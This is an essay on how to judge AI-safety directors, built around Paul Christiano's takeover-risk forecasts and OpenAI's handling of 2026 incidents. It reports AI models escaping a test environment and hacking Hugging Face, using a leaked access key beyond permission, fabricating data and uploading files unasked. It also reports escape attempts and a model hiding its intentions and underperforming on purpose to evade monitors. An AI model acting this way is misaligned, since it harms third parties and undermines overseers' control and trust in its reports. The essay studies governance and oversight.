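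The people who appointed Christiano can see from his forecast what he believes, but it is much harder to tell from it whether he judges risk well.

### From 4 per cent to "more like" 10

Christiano's September estimate rested on two steps. First, he thought AI systems might start doing AI research without people in anywhere from several months to several years. Within six months after that, the field might make more progress in algorithms than in the near-decade since researchers invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He believed this would produce superintelligent systems. Second, he expected people to lose control of such systems permanently unless alignment methods became more robust.

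He returned to the subject several times that autumn.

| Date in 2026 | What he said | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September | 4 per cent risk of catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year |
| 9 September | 15 per cent risk of the same | Three years |
| October | A "real chance" of AI systems that humanity could hardly defeat if they turned against it | Six to 18 months |
| 9 November | A "high risk" of an AI takeover | Three years |
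| 16 November | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" of a takeover | One year |

Christiano's October remark to reporters, which appears in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, is about what AI systems could do if they wanted to. It does not revise his 4 per cent estimate, as he may have thought it fairly unlikely that they would want to.

In November Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, a series on AI safety in Toronto. He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the US military. He declined to give a probability because, he said, there was no quantitative model to consult and no reference class (a set of similar past cases) from which to estimate one. But he did say that a takeover would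 be something like a coin flip if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces the lectures.

A week later, Christiano gave a more specific estimate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Constantin (2026) reported it in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* and noted that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen.

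Christiano's words were less precise than the headline. "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" rules out 1 per cent but could mean 7 or 15. It could arguably even describe his original 4 per cent, since 4 is four times 1 but 10 is only two and a half times 4. He had clearly become more worried, because he went on to explain what had changed his mind, but his remark does not establish that he revised his estimate from 4 per cent to exactly 10.

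*On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Christiano's two main reasons at length. AI systems had become far better at research problems in mathematics and computer science, and Anthropic and METR had reported data consistent with the pace of AI progress having roughly doubled over the previous six to 12 months. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he had raised his probability of a sustained acceleration from 50 per cent to about two-thirds in two months, based on data in which he had low confidence.

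### Do the numbers fit together?

A panel can check an estimate for consistency without waiting for the outcome. If the risk were 4 per cent every year, the chance of getting through three years would be 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.96, or about 88.5 per cent, so the three-year risk would be about 11.5 per cent.

Christiano put the risk over three years at 15 per cent, so he must have expected the danger to grow. His estimate leaves an 85 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout that period. Dividing 0.85 by 0.96, the chance of avoiding it in the first year, gives 0.885 for the other two years together. The square root of 0.885 is 0.941, which implies a risk of about 5.9 per cent in each later year if the catastrophe has not already happened. This fits his argument, because he thought full automation of AI research might be several years away. Someone who gave the same reasons but estimated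 4 per cent for the first year and 11 per cent for all three would have been predicting a slight fall in the danger after the first year, and a panel could have asked why.

The November figures are harder to reconcile. If all the danger came from a sustained acceleration, raising its probability from a half to two-thirds would increase a 4 per cent risk to only about 5.3 per cent. To get near 10 per cent, Christiano must also have come to think that the acceleration would arrive sooner or be more dangerous. His comments about the pace of progress suggest that he expected it sooner.

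He also told Patel there was maybe a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if the industry did not slow down, and he thought a loss of control quite likely during such a rapid advance. If "quite likely" means 75 per cent, the risk without a slowdown would be about 25 per cent. That fits his statement that it would be "significantly more than" 10 per cent, but for the overall risk to be only 10 per cent, he would need to expect a slowdown, or expect some of the takeovers to come after that year.

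In his second lecture he said there was no evidence that progress would slow in the next four years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He seems to have meant that AI would not soon reach natural limits, which does not rule out a deliberate slowdown. A panel could usefully ask him how likely he thinks a deliberate slowdown is, because much of the difference between 10 and 25 per cent depends on it.

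Consistency is a low bar. A candidate can pass by being careful with arithmetic and still be badly wrong about AI.

### Why the outcome cannot grade him

If another candidate had put the one-year risk at 1 per cent, a year without a catastrophe would favour that estimate by only 1.03 to 1 (99 per cent divided by 96 per cent). Someone who had thought the two estimates equally credible should then think the lower one is 50.8 per cent likely to be the better estimate.

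Evidence from more quiet years would accumulate very slowly. It would take 98 in a row to favour the rival by 20 to 1, a fairly common standard for strong evidence.

If Christiano were right, the evidence would take even longer to show it. The calculation treats each year as an independent trial and goes as follows:

- In 4 trials out of 100 a catastrophe happens. Christiano gave it four times the rival's probability, so it multiplies the evidence for him by 4.
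- In the other 96 trials nothing happens, which multiplies the evidence for him by 96/99, or about 0.97.
- Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386 and that of 96/99 is −0.0308, so the average gain per trial is 0.04 × 1.386 − 0.96 × 0.0308, or about 0.0259.
- The logarithm of 20 is 2.996. Dividing it by 0.0259 gives about 116 trials.

Those 116 trials would include four or five irreversible catastrophes on average. Real years are also not independent trials, because the same companies develop AI each year, using methods that build on each other. Waiting longer therefore cannot provide a fair test of this forecast.

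The Brier score, the usual way of grading forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better.

| One-year forecast | Score after a quiet year | Score after a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 0 | 1 |
| 1 per cent | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |
| 4 per cent | 0.0016 | 0.9216 |
| 10 per cent | 0.0100 | 0.8100 |

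After a year without a catastrophe, the rival scores 0.0001 and Christiano 0.0016. Both scores are excellent, and someone who had called a catastrophe impossible would score a perfect 0. If 4 per cent is the true risk, Christiano's forecast does better on average, at 0.0384 against 0.0393. But that advantage comes entirely from the years with a catastrophe, when probably no one would be able to grade forecasts or choose directors.

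His November remark, if read as 10 per cent, would be somewhat easier to test. A quiet year would favour the rival estimate of 1 per cent by 1.1 to 1. If 10 per cent were right, it would take about 21 independent trials to reach 20-to-1 evidence for it, which is still far more than any appointer will get.

A year without a catastrophe could also mean that the warning worked. If Christiano persuades OpenAI to take a precaution that prevents one, his score will be worse than if he had predicted nothing.

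Some people will nevertheless treat a quiet 2027 as proof that he was wrong. In *AI #194*, thezvi argues that forecasters like him should lose only some credibility, about as much as the pollster Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016. If anything, this overstates the loss. Silver gave Donald Trump about a 29 per cent chance when others gave him 1 per cent, so a Clinton victory would have favoured the others' forecasts by about 1.4 to 1.

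### Questions that come due sooner

An appointer can learn more from forecasts about smaller events. Suppose a candidate gives each of a set of events a 70 per cent chance, a rival gives each a 50 per cent chance, and the candidate is right about the odds. About 36 independent questions would then give 20-to-1 evidence in favour of the candidate's forecasts over the rival's. A candidate could answer that many in an afternoon and have most of the results within a year.

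Christiano has made several claims that could become questions of this kind. In Toronto he cited a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, made up of freelance jobs that take about ten hours each. According to Infobae, AI systems completed fewer than 2 per cent of the jobs acceptably a year earlier and around 40 per cent by November. A panel could ask him for the probability that the figure will pass 70 per cent by a given date. He also suggested that machine learning could see a surge like the one in mathematics, and told Patel that fixing the developers' security would take at least months and possibly six to 12. These last two claims would need more exact wording before anyone could score them.

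A panel might also usefully ask how likely a developer is to report another escape from a test environment within six months, or how likely an outside evaluator is to find a model hiding its reasoning. Such incidents are closer to a safety committee's work than benchmark scores are, but developers partly control the answers because an undisclosed incident counts as one that didn't happen.

The questions also overlap. If AI progress speeds up generally, a candidate who expected this will do well on a dozen questions at once, but the panel will have learned only that the candidate was right about that one trend.

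Christiano's record is mixed by his own account. He told Patel that he was happy with many of his old predictions, but that his most obvious mistake was to expect much slower progress. In 2023 he put his chances of transformative AI at 15 per cent by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2040. By November 2026 he gave superintelligence maybe one chance in three within a year if nobody slowed down. The two forecasts don't describe quite the same thing, but the later one clearly expects faster progress. He deserves credit for volunteering the mistake. But he erred by expecting progress too late, which is more dangerous in a safety director than expecting it too early.

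Rob Wiblin, who introduced the published lectures, called Christiano one of the most calibrated people he had ever met. Wiblin has followed Christiano's work for over a decade, so his praise carries more weight than an ordinary compliment. But calibration can be measured, and a reference cannot replace a list of forecasts with their results. Wiblin also said that Christiano had published little in recent years, which leaves less to measure.

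### Does near-term accuracy say anything about long-term risk?

The nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute has come closest to testing this. Between June and October 2022 it ran a forecasting tournament on existential risks. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters (people with outstanding results in earlier tournaments) and 80 were experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another. The questions covered periods ending between 2024 and 2100.

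The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent. The median AI expert said 3 per cent, about eight times as much. Months of discussion did little to close the gap.

In 2025 the institute checked the short-term forecasts that had come due. Superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. The institute found no clear relationship between people's short-term accuracy and how worried they were about the long term, so an appointment panel that picked the most accurate forecasters would not clearly have favoured the worried or the unworried.

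Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 per cent. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI did so in July 2025. That result favours the experts' forecast by 3.7 to 1, as much as 43 years without a catastrophe would favour a forecast of 1 per cent annual risk over one of 4 per cent. But it is only one question, and the experts had no such lead across the whole set of questions.

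The lack of a correlation may mean that predicting next year's benchmarks and predicting the end of human control are different skills. It may also be partly due to who took part, since nearly all the participants were well informed or had excellent records, and a correlation is hard to find among people who are all fairly good. Either way, near-term accuracy can help show whether a candidate follows the field closely and learns from mistakes, but not whether 1 per cent or 10 per cent is the right estimate for a catastrophe.

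### Saying in advance what would change one's mind

Christiano explained in November what had changed his mind, which many forecasters don't do. It would have been more informative if he had said in September what kind of evidence would change his mind, because almost anyone can find a reason afterwards.

Christiano, for example, considered the METR report the main new evidence of the previous few days. thezvi thought it was what one would have expected, because its private data matched the public trends and what employees had been saying. If thezvi is right, the report should hardly have changed the views of anyone who had been paying attention. Christiano could answer that the public data were very noisy and that an independent look at the private data made them more trustworthy. There would be less to argue about if both men had written down beforehand what they expected METR to find and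 how much each possible finding would change their views.

Advance statements also show when a director updates in only one direction. Suppose a director's estimate is 10 per cent, and she thinks the next report is equally likely to show that progress is accelerating or has levelled off. If she would go up to 15 per cent after the first result, she has to come down to 5 after the second, because her current estimate should equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later. A director who says she would go up to 15 or stay at 10 should already be at 12.5. The same test can be used to spot a director whose estimate only ever goes down.

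Before a release, each member of a safety committee could write down which test result would make them vote for a delay, and the staff would then run the test. This would make it harder for a member to explain away a bad result once everyone knows how much a delay would cost. It would also protect a cautious member from the suspicion that no result would have satisfied them.

### Recording reasons and reviewing decisions

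For a sitting director, the most relevant evidence is a series of actual decisions with the reasons recorded at the time. A useful record would be short, and each member would write one before hearing how the others intended to vote. It would contain:

- the options the member considered and the one they chose
- the probability they gave to each serious failure, and the date by which it would have shown up
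- the evidence they relied on, and anything they asked management for and did not get
- the result that would have changed their vote.

People who know how a decision turned out tend to judge it by the result. A committee can look reckless because a well-tested model it approved had a freak accident, or sensible because no harm followed when it ignored a clear warning. Reviewers can reduce this bias by reading the record as it stood when the decision was made, without knowing the outcome. They would first ask whether the estimated probability of harm was reasonable given the evidence, and then whether it was low enough to justify going ahead. They also need to review decisions that turned out well, because otherwise directors will have to explain their decisions only after bad outcomes.

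Records become more informative as they accumulate. Suppose a committee approves 20 releases and gives each a 5 per cent chance of a serious containment failure. It should expect one failure. Even if every estimate were right, there would be about a one in four chance of two or more failures, so that result would be weak evidence against the committee. The chance of four or more would be less than 2 per cent, so that result would give the appointers good reason to think the committee was underestimating the danger. This test works for failures that are serious enough to matter and common enough to count, so smaller incidents are valuable evidence about directors.

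In practice, reviewers cannot easily ignore the outcome of a widely reported incident. A document showing that directors knowingly accepted a 5 per cent risk would also help anyone suing the company, so its lawyers might advise members to write as little as possible. Members might then write for a future judge instead of for their colleagues. The Foundation could limit the problem by giving the records to a small outside panel and publishing only the number of decisions and how well the probabilities had matched the results. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI's or Anthropic's committee keeps such records.

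### Knowing the risk and acting on it

A director can estimate a danger correctly and still vote with everyone else. A forecasting record does not show how someone behaves when colleagues are impatient and a competitor has just released a similar model.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Christiano's statement pointed out that he had presumably signed an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2021 and had never mentioned it publicly. The commenter thought this was evidence against his willingness to speak out. Christiano confirmed that he had signed the standard agreement and had not addressed it in public before. He explained why in detail, and the person who had passed on the concern found the explanation reasonable. He added that he owns no OpenAI equity, which removes one motive for staying quiet. A harsher critic took his joining the board as a commitment not to discuss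 AI companies honestly.

His conduct since then counts against that prediction. Two months after joining, he publicly said that developers should immediately stop improving their training algorithms because their security was too weak to keep the results from being stolen. Constantin reported that he said unsophisticated intruders had recently got into OpenAI and Anthropic, and that he admitted few people shared his view. It takes some courage for a director to say this about his own company, though speaking as a private citizen is still easier than outvoting the other directors.

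Appointers therefore need evidence of courage as well as accuracy. Courage alone is little advantage on a safety committee, because a brave member who badly misjudges the danger will fight hard for the wrong decision.

### Numbers with a purpose

People may also publish a number for its effect, and Christiano had reasons to go high or low. A new director might choose a low figure to avoid embarrassing his colleagues. Several LessWrong commenters discussed whether his role had led him to soften his writing, though one found the statement stark compared with his earlier work. A high figure might help the nonprofit he runs, the Alignment Research Center, raise money. Infobae relayed Gizmodo's remark that some AI safety organisations raise money and that urgency helps, although Gizmodo thought it cynical to consider only that motive.

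According to BetaKit, Christiano said in October that his own nonprofit's chance of success was closer to 10 per cent than 50. This is some evidence against the fundraising explanation, because someone whose main aim was to attract donors would be unlikely to give such a low estimate.

His wording varies with the audience. He described the risk in far more frightening terms in Toronto than in a footnote, telling people there that the most likely reason most of them would die was an AI accident. Cancer accounts for roughly a quarter of deaths in Canada, so taken literally the claim implies a lifetime risk of dying from AI of more than a quarter. That is consistent with 15 per cent over three years, because he thinks much of the risk lies further ahead.

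In theory the Brier score discourages forecasters from misstating their beliefs, because they get the best average score by reporting what they really believe. For rare events the incentive is tiny. Someone who believes 4 per cent and says 1 worsens their expected score by only 0.0009, which is too little to outweigh the prospect of a board seat or a large grant. Appointers can do better by asking for a confidential estimate before the interview and comparing it with the candidate's public statements. They can also ask for the near-term forecasts that the public estimate implies. A candidate who privately expects little to change in the next year will find it hard to answer 30 such questions honestly and still defend a 10 per cent risk of takeover.

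### Selecting for one view of risk

If the people choosing directors appointed only those who put the risk at 10 per cent, or only those who put it at 0.1 per cent, nobody on the committee would be likely to notice a shared mistake. Employees worried about safety have sometimes left AI companies in groups, so the opinions a board hears from inside may already be more uniform than those in the field.

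A committee whose members hold different views also tends to forecast better. Suppose one member gives a dangerous capability a 40 per cent chance of appearing within six months, another gives it 80 per cent, and it does appear in that time. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.36 and 0.04, an average of 0.20. The average of their forecasts, 60 per cent, scores 0.16. An averaged forecast never scores worse than the average of the members' scores, and the further apart their forecasts are, the more averaging helps.

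Appointers have a reason to choose someone else if a candidate cannot explain their risk estimate or says no evidence could change it, whether the estimate is 0.1 per cent or 50 per cent. The size of the estimate matters less than it seems to. Members who put the risk from a particular model at 1 per cent and 10 per cent may well both vote to delay it, because even a 1 per cent chance of permanently losing control is very high. They are more likely to disagree about how much risk is worth taking, so appointers should ask candidates about that separately.

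## Who answered for safety decisions after the incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI repeatedly had to decide how much risk to accept. AI agents it was testing had broken into another company's systems, and it was preparing to release its most capable model so far. It explained most of its decisions in some detail, but its main statements did not name the person, board or committee that made them.

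### The incidents

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had made them less likely to refuse. The models escaped the test environment, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, to get information that would improve their scores. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and made it public the week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*.

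Many news reports described the models as "going rogue". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that people had given the models both the task they were pursuing and the access they had. It is hard to hold anyone responsible for a model that went rogue, but if the barriers around a test were too weak, whoever decided they were good enough can be held responsible.

OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September, as Fried and Sabin reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026). In one, a model looking for a county's earnings figures found an exposed access key online and used it without permission. When it still could not get the figures, it made them up. Other models uploaded files to public websites without asking the user. OpenAI had discovered at least two of the six on 25 May, nearly four months before it disclosed them, according to Financial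 Express's *Self-generated prompts & deception*.

Anthropic had incidents too, and by the autumn both companies were reportedly investigating tens of thousands, including attempts to escape test environments and hijack websites, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. Anthropic disclosed that its Opus 5.5 model had tried to escape in 1.5 per cent of test runs. Incident counts are a poor way to compare the two companies, because a company that looks harder will find more incidents.

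### Who decided and who explained

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI decided | Who explained it |
|---|---|---|
| July | To pause research runs in which its most advanced models could run code or use internet tools | Company statement, 18 August |
| Announced 18 August | To pause reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and hold back its largest planned run | The same statement |
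| 28 August | To restart the largest run | Company statement, 1 September |
| 1 September | To classify its new model, Astra, as a "critical" cybersecurity risk | The same statement, and Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research |
| 3 September | To release the model as GPT-6 Astra | Company statement |
| 28 September | To withhold the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra | Saachi Jain, head of safety |

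OpenAI's three statements, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), *Path to Astra* (2026) and *Safety overview* (2026), all attribute the decisions to "we". Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Glaese briefed journalists on what Astra could do, but this does not show that she made the decisions.

Under OpenAI's own policy, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, according to *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). So Altman was probably responsible for releasing GPT-6 Astra and for withholding its successor, unless he delegated those decisions. OpenAI has not said who ordered the training pauses or who approved the July test.

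Altman has answered for the incidents in general terms. "It's all bad. It all shouldn't happen," he told Fortune, in an interview summarised in Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. He also said he would be happy to stand up in front of investors and apologise for a decision that cost them money but was good for humanity. That promise concerns future decisions and leaves open who judged the barriers around the July test sufficient.

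The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, so it presumably reviewed Astra. OpenAI did not mention the committee in any of the three statements, and no public record shows whether its members voted. Raj reported that Christiano said the recent incidents suggest the dangers of AI agents are no longer merely theoretical. Kolter, the committee's chair, does not appear to have made a comparable public statement.

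#### Releasing one model and withholding the next

The committee's reasons would be especially useful for the release of GPT-6 Astra, because the evidence was mixed. OpenAI had modelled a test on the July attack, with tempting targets around the assigned task. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went for those targets in 56 per cent of runs without safeguards, and Astra never did. But OpenAI also found that Astra was better at hiding its intentions. When researchers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught.

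Good test results are less reassuring when a model can hide its intentions. OpenAI responded that it had mostly seen Astra do this when instructed to evade its monitors, and that Astra broke fewer rules overall than its predecessor. Reasonable people could have approved the release on this evidence or asked to delay it by a month. OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but outsiders do not know who weighed these findings or whether anyone disagreed.

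At the end of September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. RedState's *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (2026) quoted Jain as saying that OpenAI has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. OpenAI had also paused training and testing of its latest models. Toner, who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, called taking more time "a good decision", according to WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026).

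This is real evidence that OpenAI will give up a release for safety reasons, but much weaker evidence that its committee works. Christiano had joined 19 days before the announcement, but nothing public shows that he or the other members took part in the decision. The company's safety staff may have reached it without them.

#### Decisions that cannot wait for a committee

Staff on duty now make some of the decisions to stop an activity. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, a serious alert from its monitoring system goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity that triggered it.

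No part-time director could act that fast. The committee could still check afterwards whether the teams had paused runs when they should have, and whether anyone suffered for stopping an expensive run over a false alarm. Staff who expect to be blamed for false alarms will probably find reasons to dismiss the next alarm.

It is unclear, even on paper, who has the final say over releases at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus to leave such decisions to the board. If Anthropic released a model that later did serious harm, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the directors had approved it.

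### Who lost a post

OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model that played a key role in the Hugging Face attack, according to Fortune (2026). The company has not announced that any executive or director lost their job because of the attack. Its head of safety left in July, reportedly as part of a reorganisation.

The best-known dismissals that followed were of Korbak, Balesni and Wang, the three safety researchers who wrote to the committee on 8 October. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into the attack, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in.

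The three safety researchers fired by OpenAI each described a different reason. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). In their letter, Korbak and colleagues said Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive message in an executive's email account, which she could still see because the IT department had not removed her access, and that she reported it within minutes.

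OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described, but it did not specify the breach. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Wiblin, a podcast host, thought the stated reasons were probably pretexts, partly because OpenAI had dismissed all three in separate meetings at the same hour. He also cited Wall Street Journal reporting that the dismissals resulted from an investigation into a leak, though the researchers deny leaking.

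Outsiders cannot settle this dispute, but the committee could by asking for the investigation's findings and interviewing the three researchers itself. The public reply to the researchers' letter came from OpenAI's "research leaders", who are part of the management that dismissed the researchers. The committee has not publicly reported any inquiry of its own.

It is not necessarily a failure that no executive lost a job. People report mistakes more readily if they do not expect punishment, so a board that dismissed someone after every incident would soon hear about fewer of them. But a board can establish who approved a test, and what that person knew, without dismissing anyone. The people who make appointments need this information when they decide whether to trust the same person with the next test.

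### How staff warnings reach directors

Employees who object can give directors information that has not passed through management. They can talk to directors privately, as Balesni says he did, use OpenAI's hotline, write an open letter, or resign and talk to the press. Private conversations give directors the most detail, but they depend on the employee knowing a director and not fearing for their job.

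WilmerHale's review of Altman's dismissal gave employees no confidential way to share information with its investigators, according to a Washington Post report cited in Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. An employee who reported something damaging about Altman would therefore have had to trust that he would not find out. OpenAI set up its hotline only after the review ended.

In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a process that lets any employee flag a suspected incident. Its safety and alignment teams review each report and sort it into one of three groups. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, OpenAI promises to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases can take longer.

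These deadlines are a big improvement on four months, and they let the committee learn about incidents even if management forgets to brief it. The weakness is that employees who report to management decide what counts as an incident and which incidents are complex, and complex cases have no fixed deadline. The attack on Hugging Face would surely have counted as complex. The committee could ask to see every report on the day an employee files it, including those that the teams reject.

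California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, provides another route by requiring large developers to let employees who work on serious risks report dangers anonymously. The company must share the reports at least once a quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. But OpenAI made every decision in the table above within a single quarter, so a warning from July could lawfully have reached the directors too late for them to act on it.

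#### What a resignation tells a board

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, saying that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control". His departure prompted several other former employees of AI companies to say why they had left. Giving up a well-paid job is good evidence that someone is sincere, but weaker evidence that they are right. Anthropic's directors already knew that many researchers held this opinion, so his warning would have been more useful to them if he had pointed to a particular test or decision.

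David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years, during which he oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. Writing in The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing models and fixing problems as they appear "guarantees periodic failures", and that AI companies need the layers of protection used at nuclear power plants and airports. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he thought he should have stayed to fight for change, but had found this nearly impossible because everything moved so fast.

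In an hour's interview, a committee member could have learned a great deal from him, including which of the 12 reports he would no longer stand behind and whether anyone had asked him to soften one. The committee could offer the same interview, without a manager present, to everyone who leaves a safety job. It would then hear from people who leave quietly as well as from those who write for magazines.

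Directors also need to allow for the fact that the most worried employees are the most likely to resign, so the opinions of those who leave are not typical of the staff. The opinions of those who stay may be biased too, because many of them own shares and some may keep quiet to protect their jobs. A petition avoids part of this problem. According to the dismissed researchers, 394 OpenAI employees signed one called Pacing the Frontier. A board cannot dismiss that many signatures as one person's grievance, although a petition gives much less detail than an interview.

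### Which outside checks bind, and whom

| Check | Can anyone enforce it? | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agreement with California | Yes, the state can go to court | The Foundation and the company |
| State laws on advanced AI | Yes | The company |
| The EU's code of practice | The code is voluntary, but the law behind it is binding | The company, which has to assign responsibility internally |
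| Embedded assessors | Only through their contracts with OpenAI | The company |
| White House accord | No | The six companies that agreed to it |

All of these put their obligations mainly on companies. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, for example, is not against the people who approved the test. This is often sensible, since a company can pay a penalty and change its practices, while an employee may have followed a bad procedure that others wrote. But it also allows a director to make a serious mistake and let the company bear all the consequences.

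The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in 2025, comes closest to dealing with individual responsibility. Its signatories, which include OpenAI and Anthropic, commit to defining who is responsible for the most serious risks at each level of the company, including who oversees the risks, who manages them and who checks that the safeguards work. If OpenAI follows the code, someone there can already name the person responsible for the July test. The code does not require OpenAI to make the name public, and any fine under the EU's AI Act would fall on the company.

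The dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI would use their departure as an excuse to pull back from METR. So far it has not, and METR is one of the embedded assessors that OpenAI announced in November. But assessors need employees to talk to them frankly, and employees now know that Korbak says he lost his job over how he talked to assessors.

The White House accord is the weakest of the five. In September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to "self-police" AI development. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it has no legal force. OpenAI and Anthropic already had board committees for safety, so that part changes little for them. The auditor could matter more, particularly if it checked whether the committees received the information they asked for.

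#### Anthropic's draft bill

California, Illinois and New York have passed the best-known state laws on advanced AI, and the Illinois law deals with outside audits. Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill that would have overridden most of them. According to Wiblin, the bill would have stopped states from requiring developers to publish their safety plans, report incidents or get independent evaluations.

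The draft would have let the federal government halt the training of a model, but the power would have been hard to use. The Commerce Secretary would have had to approve the case personally and prove to a court in Washington that the danger was imminent and that nothing less drastic would work. Any order would have lapsed after 45 days. This design would have made it clear which official was responsible for acting, but if the secretary did nothing, nobody else could have used the power.

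Wiblin thought Anthropic had an understandable reason to limit the government's discretion, because parts of the Trump administration were hostile to the company. He suggested letting state attorneys general bring cases to the same court, which would keep a judge in charge without depending on one politician. Dario Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, and the company said it would rewrite the part about state laws. The revisions it described would let states set standards for evaluators but not halt a model themselves.

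This episode is also relevant to Anthropic's directors and trustees, because a company that asks for weaker outside checks relies more on its internal ones. Anthropic has not disclosed whether its board or its trust reviewed the draft.

### Should the committee publish its votes?

There are good reasons to keep a safety committee's discussions private. Details of a model's weaknesses could help attackers. Members may also speak less freely if they expect the press to report their doubts, and they should be able to change their minds during a meeting without worrying about looking weak. Publishing the committee's reasons could also help people suing the company.

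Most of these arguments apply to the discussion, not the result. The US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee publishes how each member voted as soon as it announces a decision. It publishes minutes three weeks later and full transcripts after about five years. Its members are under pressure because their decisions move markets around the world, yet they still dissent by name. Ben Bernanke, now one of Anthropic's trustees, chaired that committee for eight years and could advise on how well this works.

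OpenAI has also weakened its own case for secrecy by promising to disclose some incidents within six business days, even if it has not fully fixed the behaviour. An unfixed flaw is usually more sensitive than how a committee's votes split on a release.

Publishing only vote totals would protect members less than it seems. If a committee of two AI researchers and three other directors split three to two over a release, most people would assume the researchers were the minority, and they might be wrong. Publishing each member's vote would prevent that mistake. It would expose members to pressure from investors, but it would also make it harder to quietly remove a member for voting to delay a model.

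Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies have to publish so little. The disagreement about acceptable risk at OpenAI is an example. Altman told Fortune that a 10 per cent chance of AI destroying humanity by the end of the decade would be unacceptable, and that OpenAI had not taken such a risk. In September, Christiano estimated a 15 per cent risk of irreversibly losing control of AI within three years. Both statements can be true, because Christiano's figure covers the whole industry and losing control need not mean extinction. But they are close enough that the committee ought to have discussed how much of the danger OpenAI is responsible for, and what Altman's limit would require it to do.

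A reasonable compromise would be for the committee to publish each decision to release or withhold a model, along with how each member voted and a page of reasons. It could hold back technical details for a year, or longer if they were still dangerous. The Foundation's board could adopt this rule without a new law. For pauses in training, which competitors could exploit, the committee might reasonably wait a few months before publishing anything. In either case, the people who reappoint its members should see the full record.
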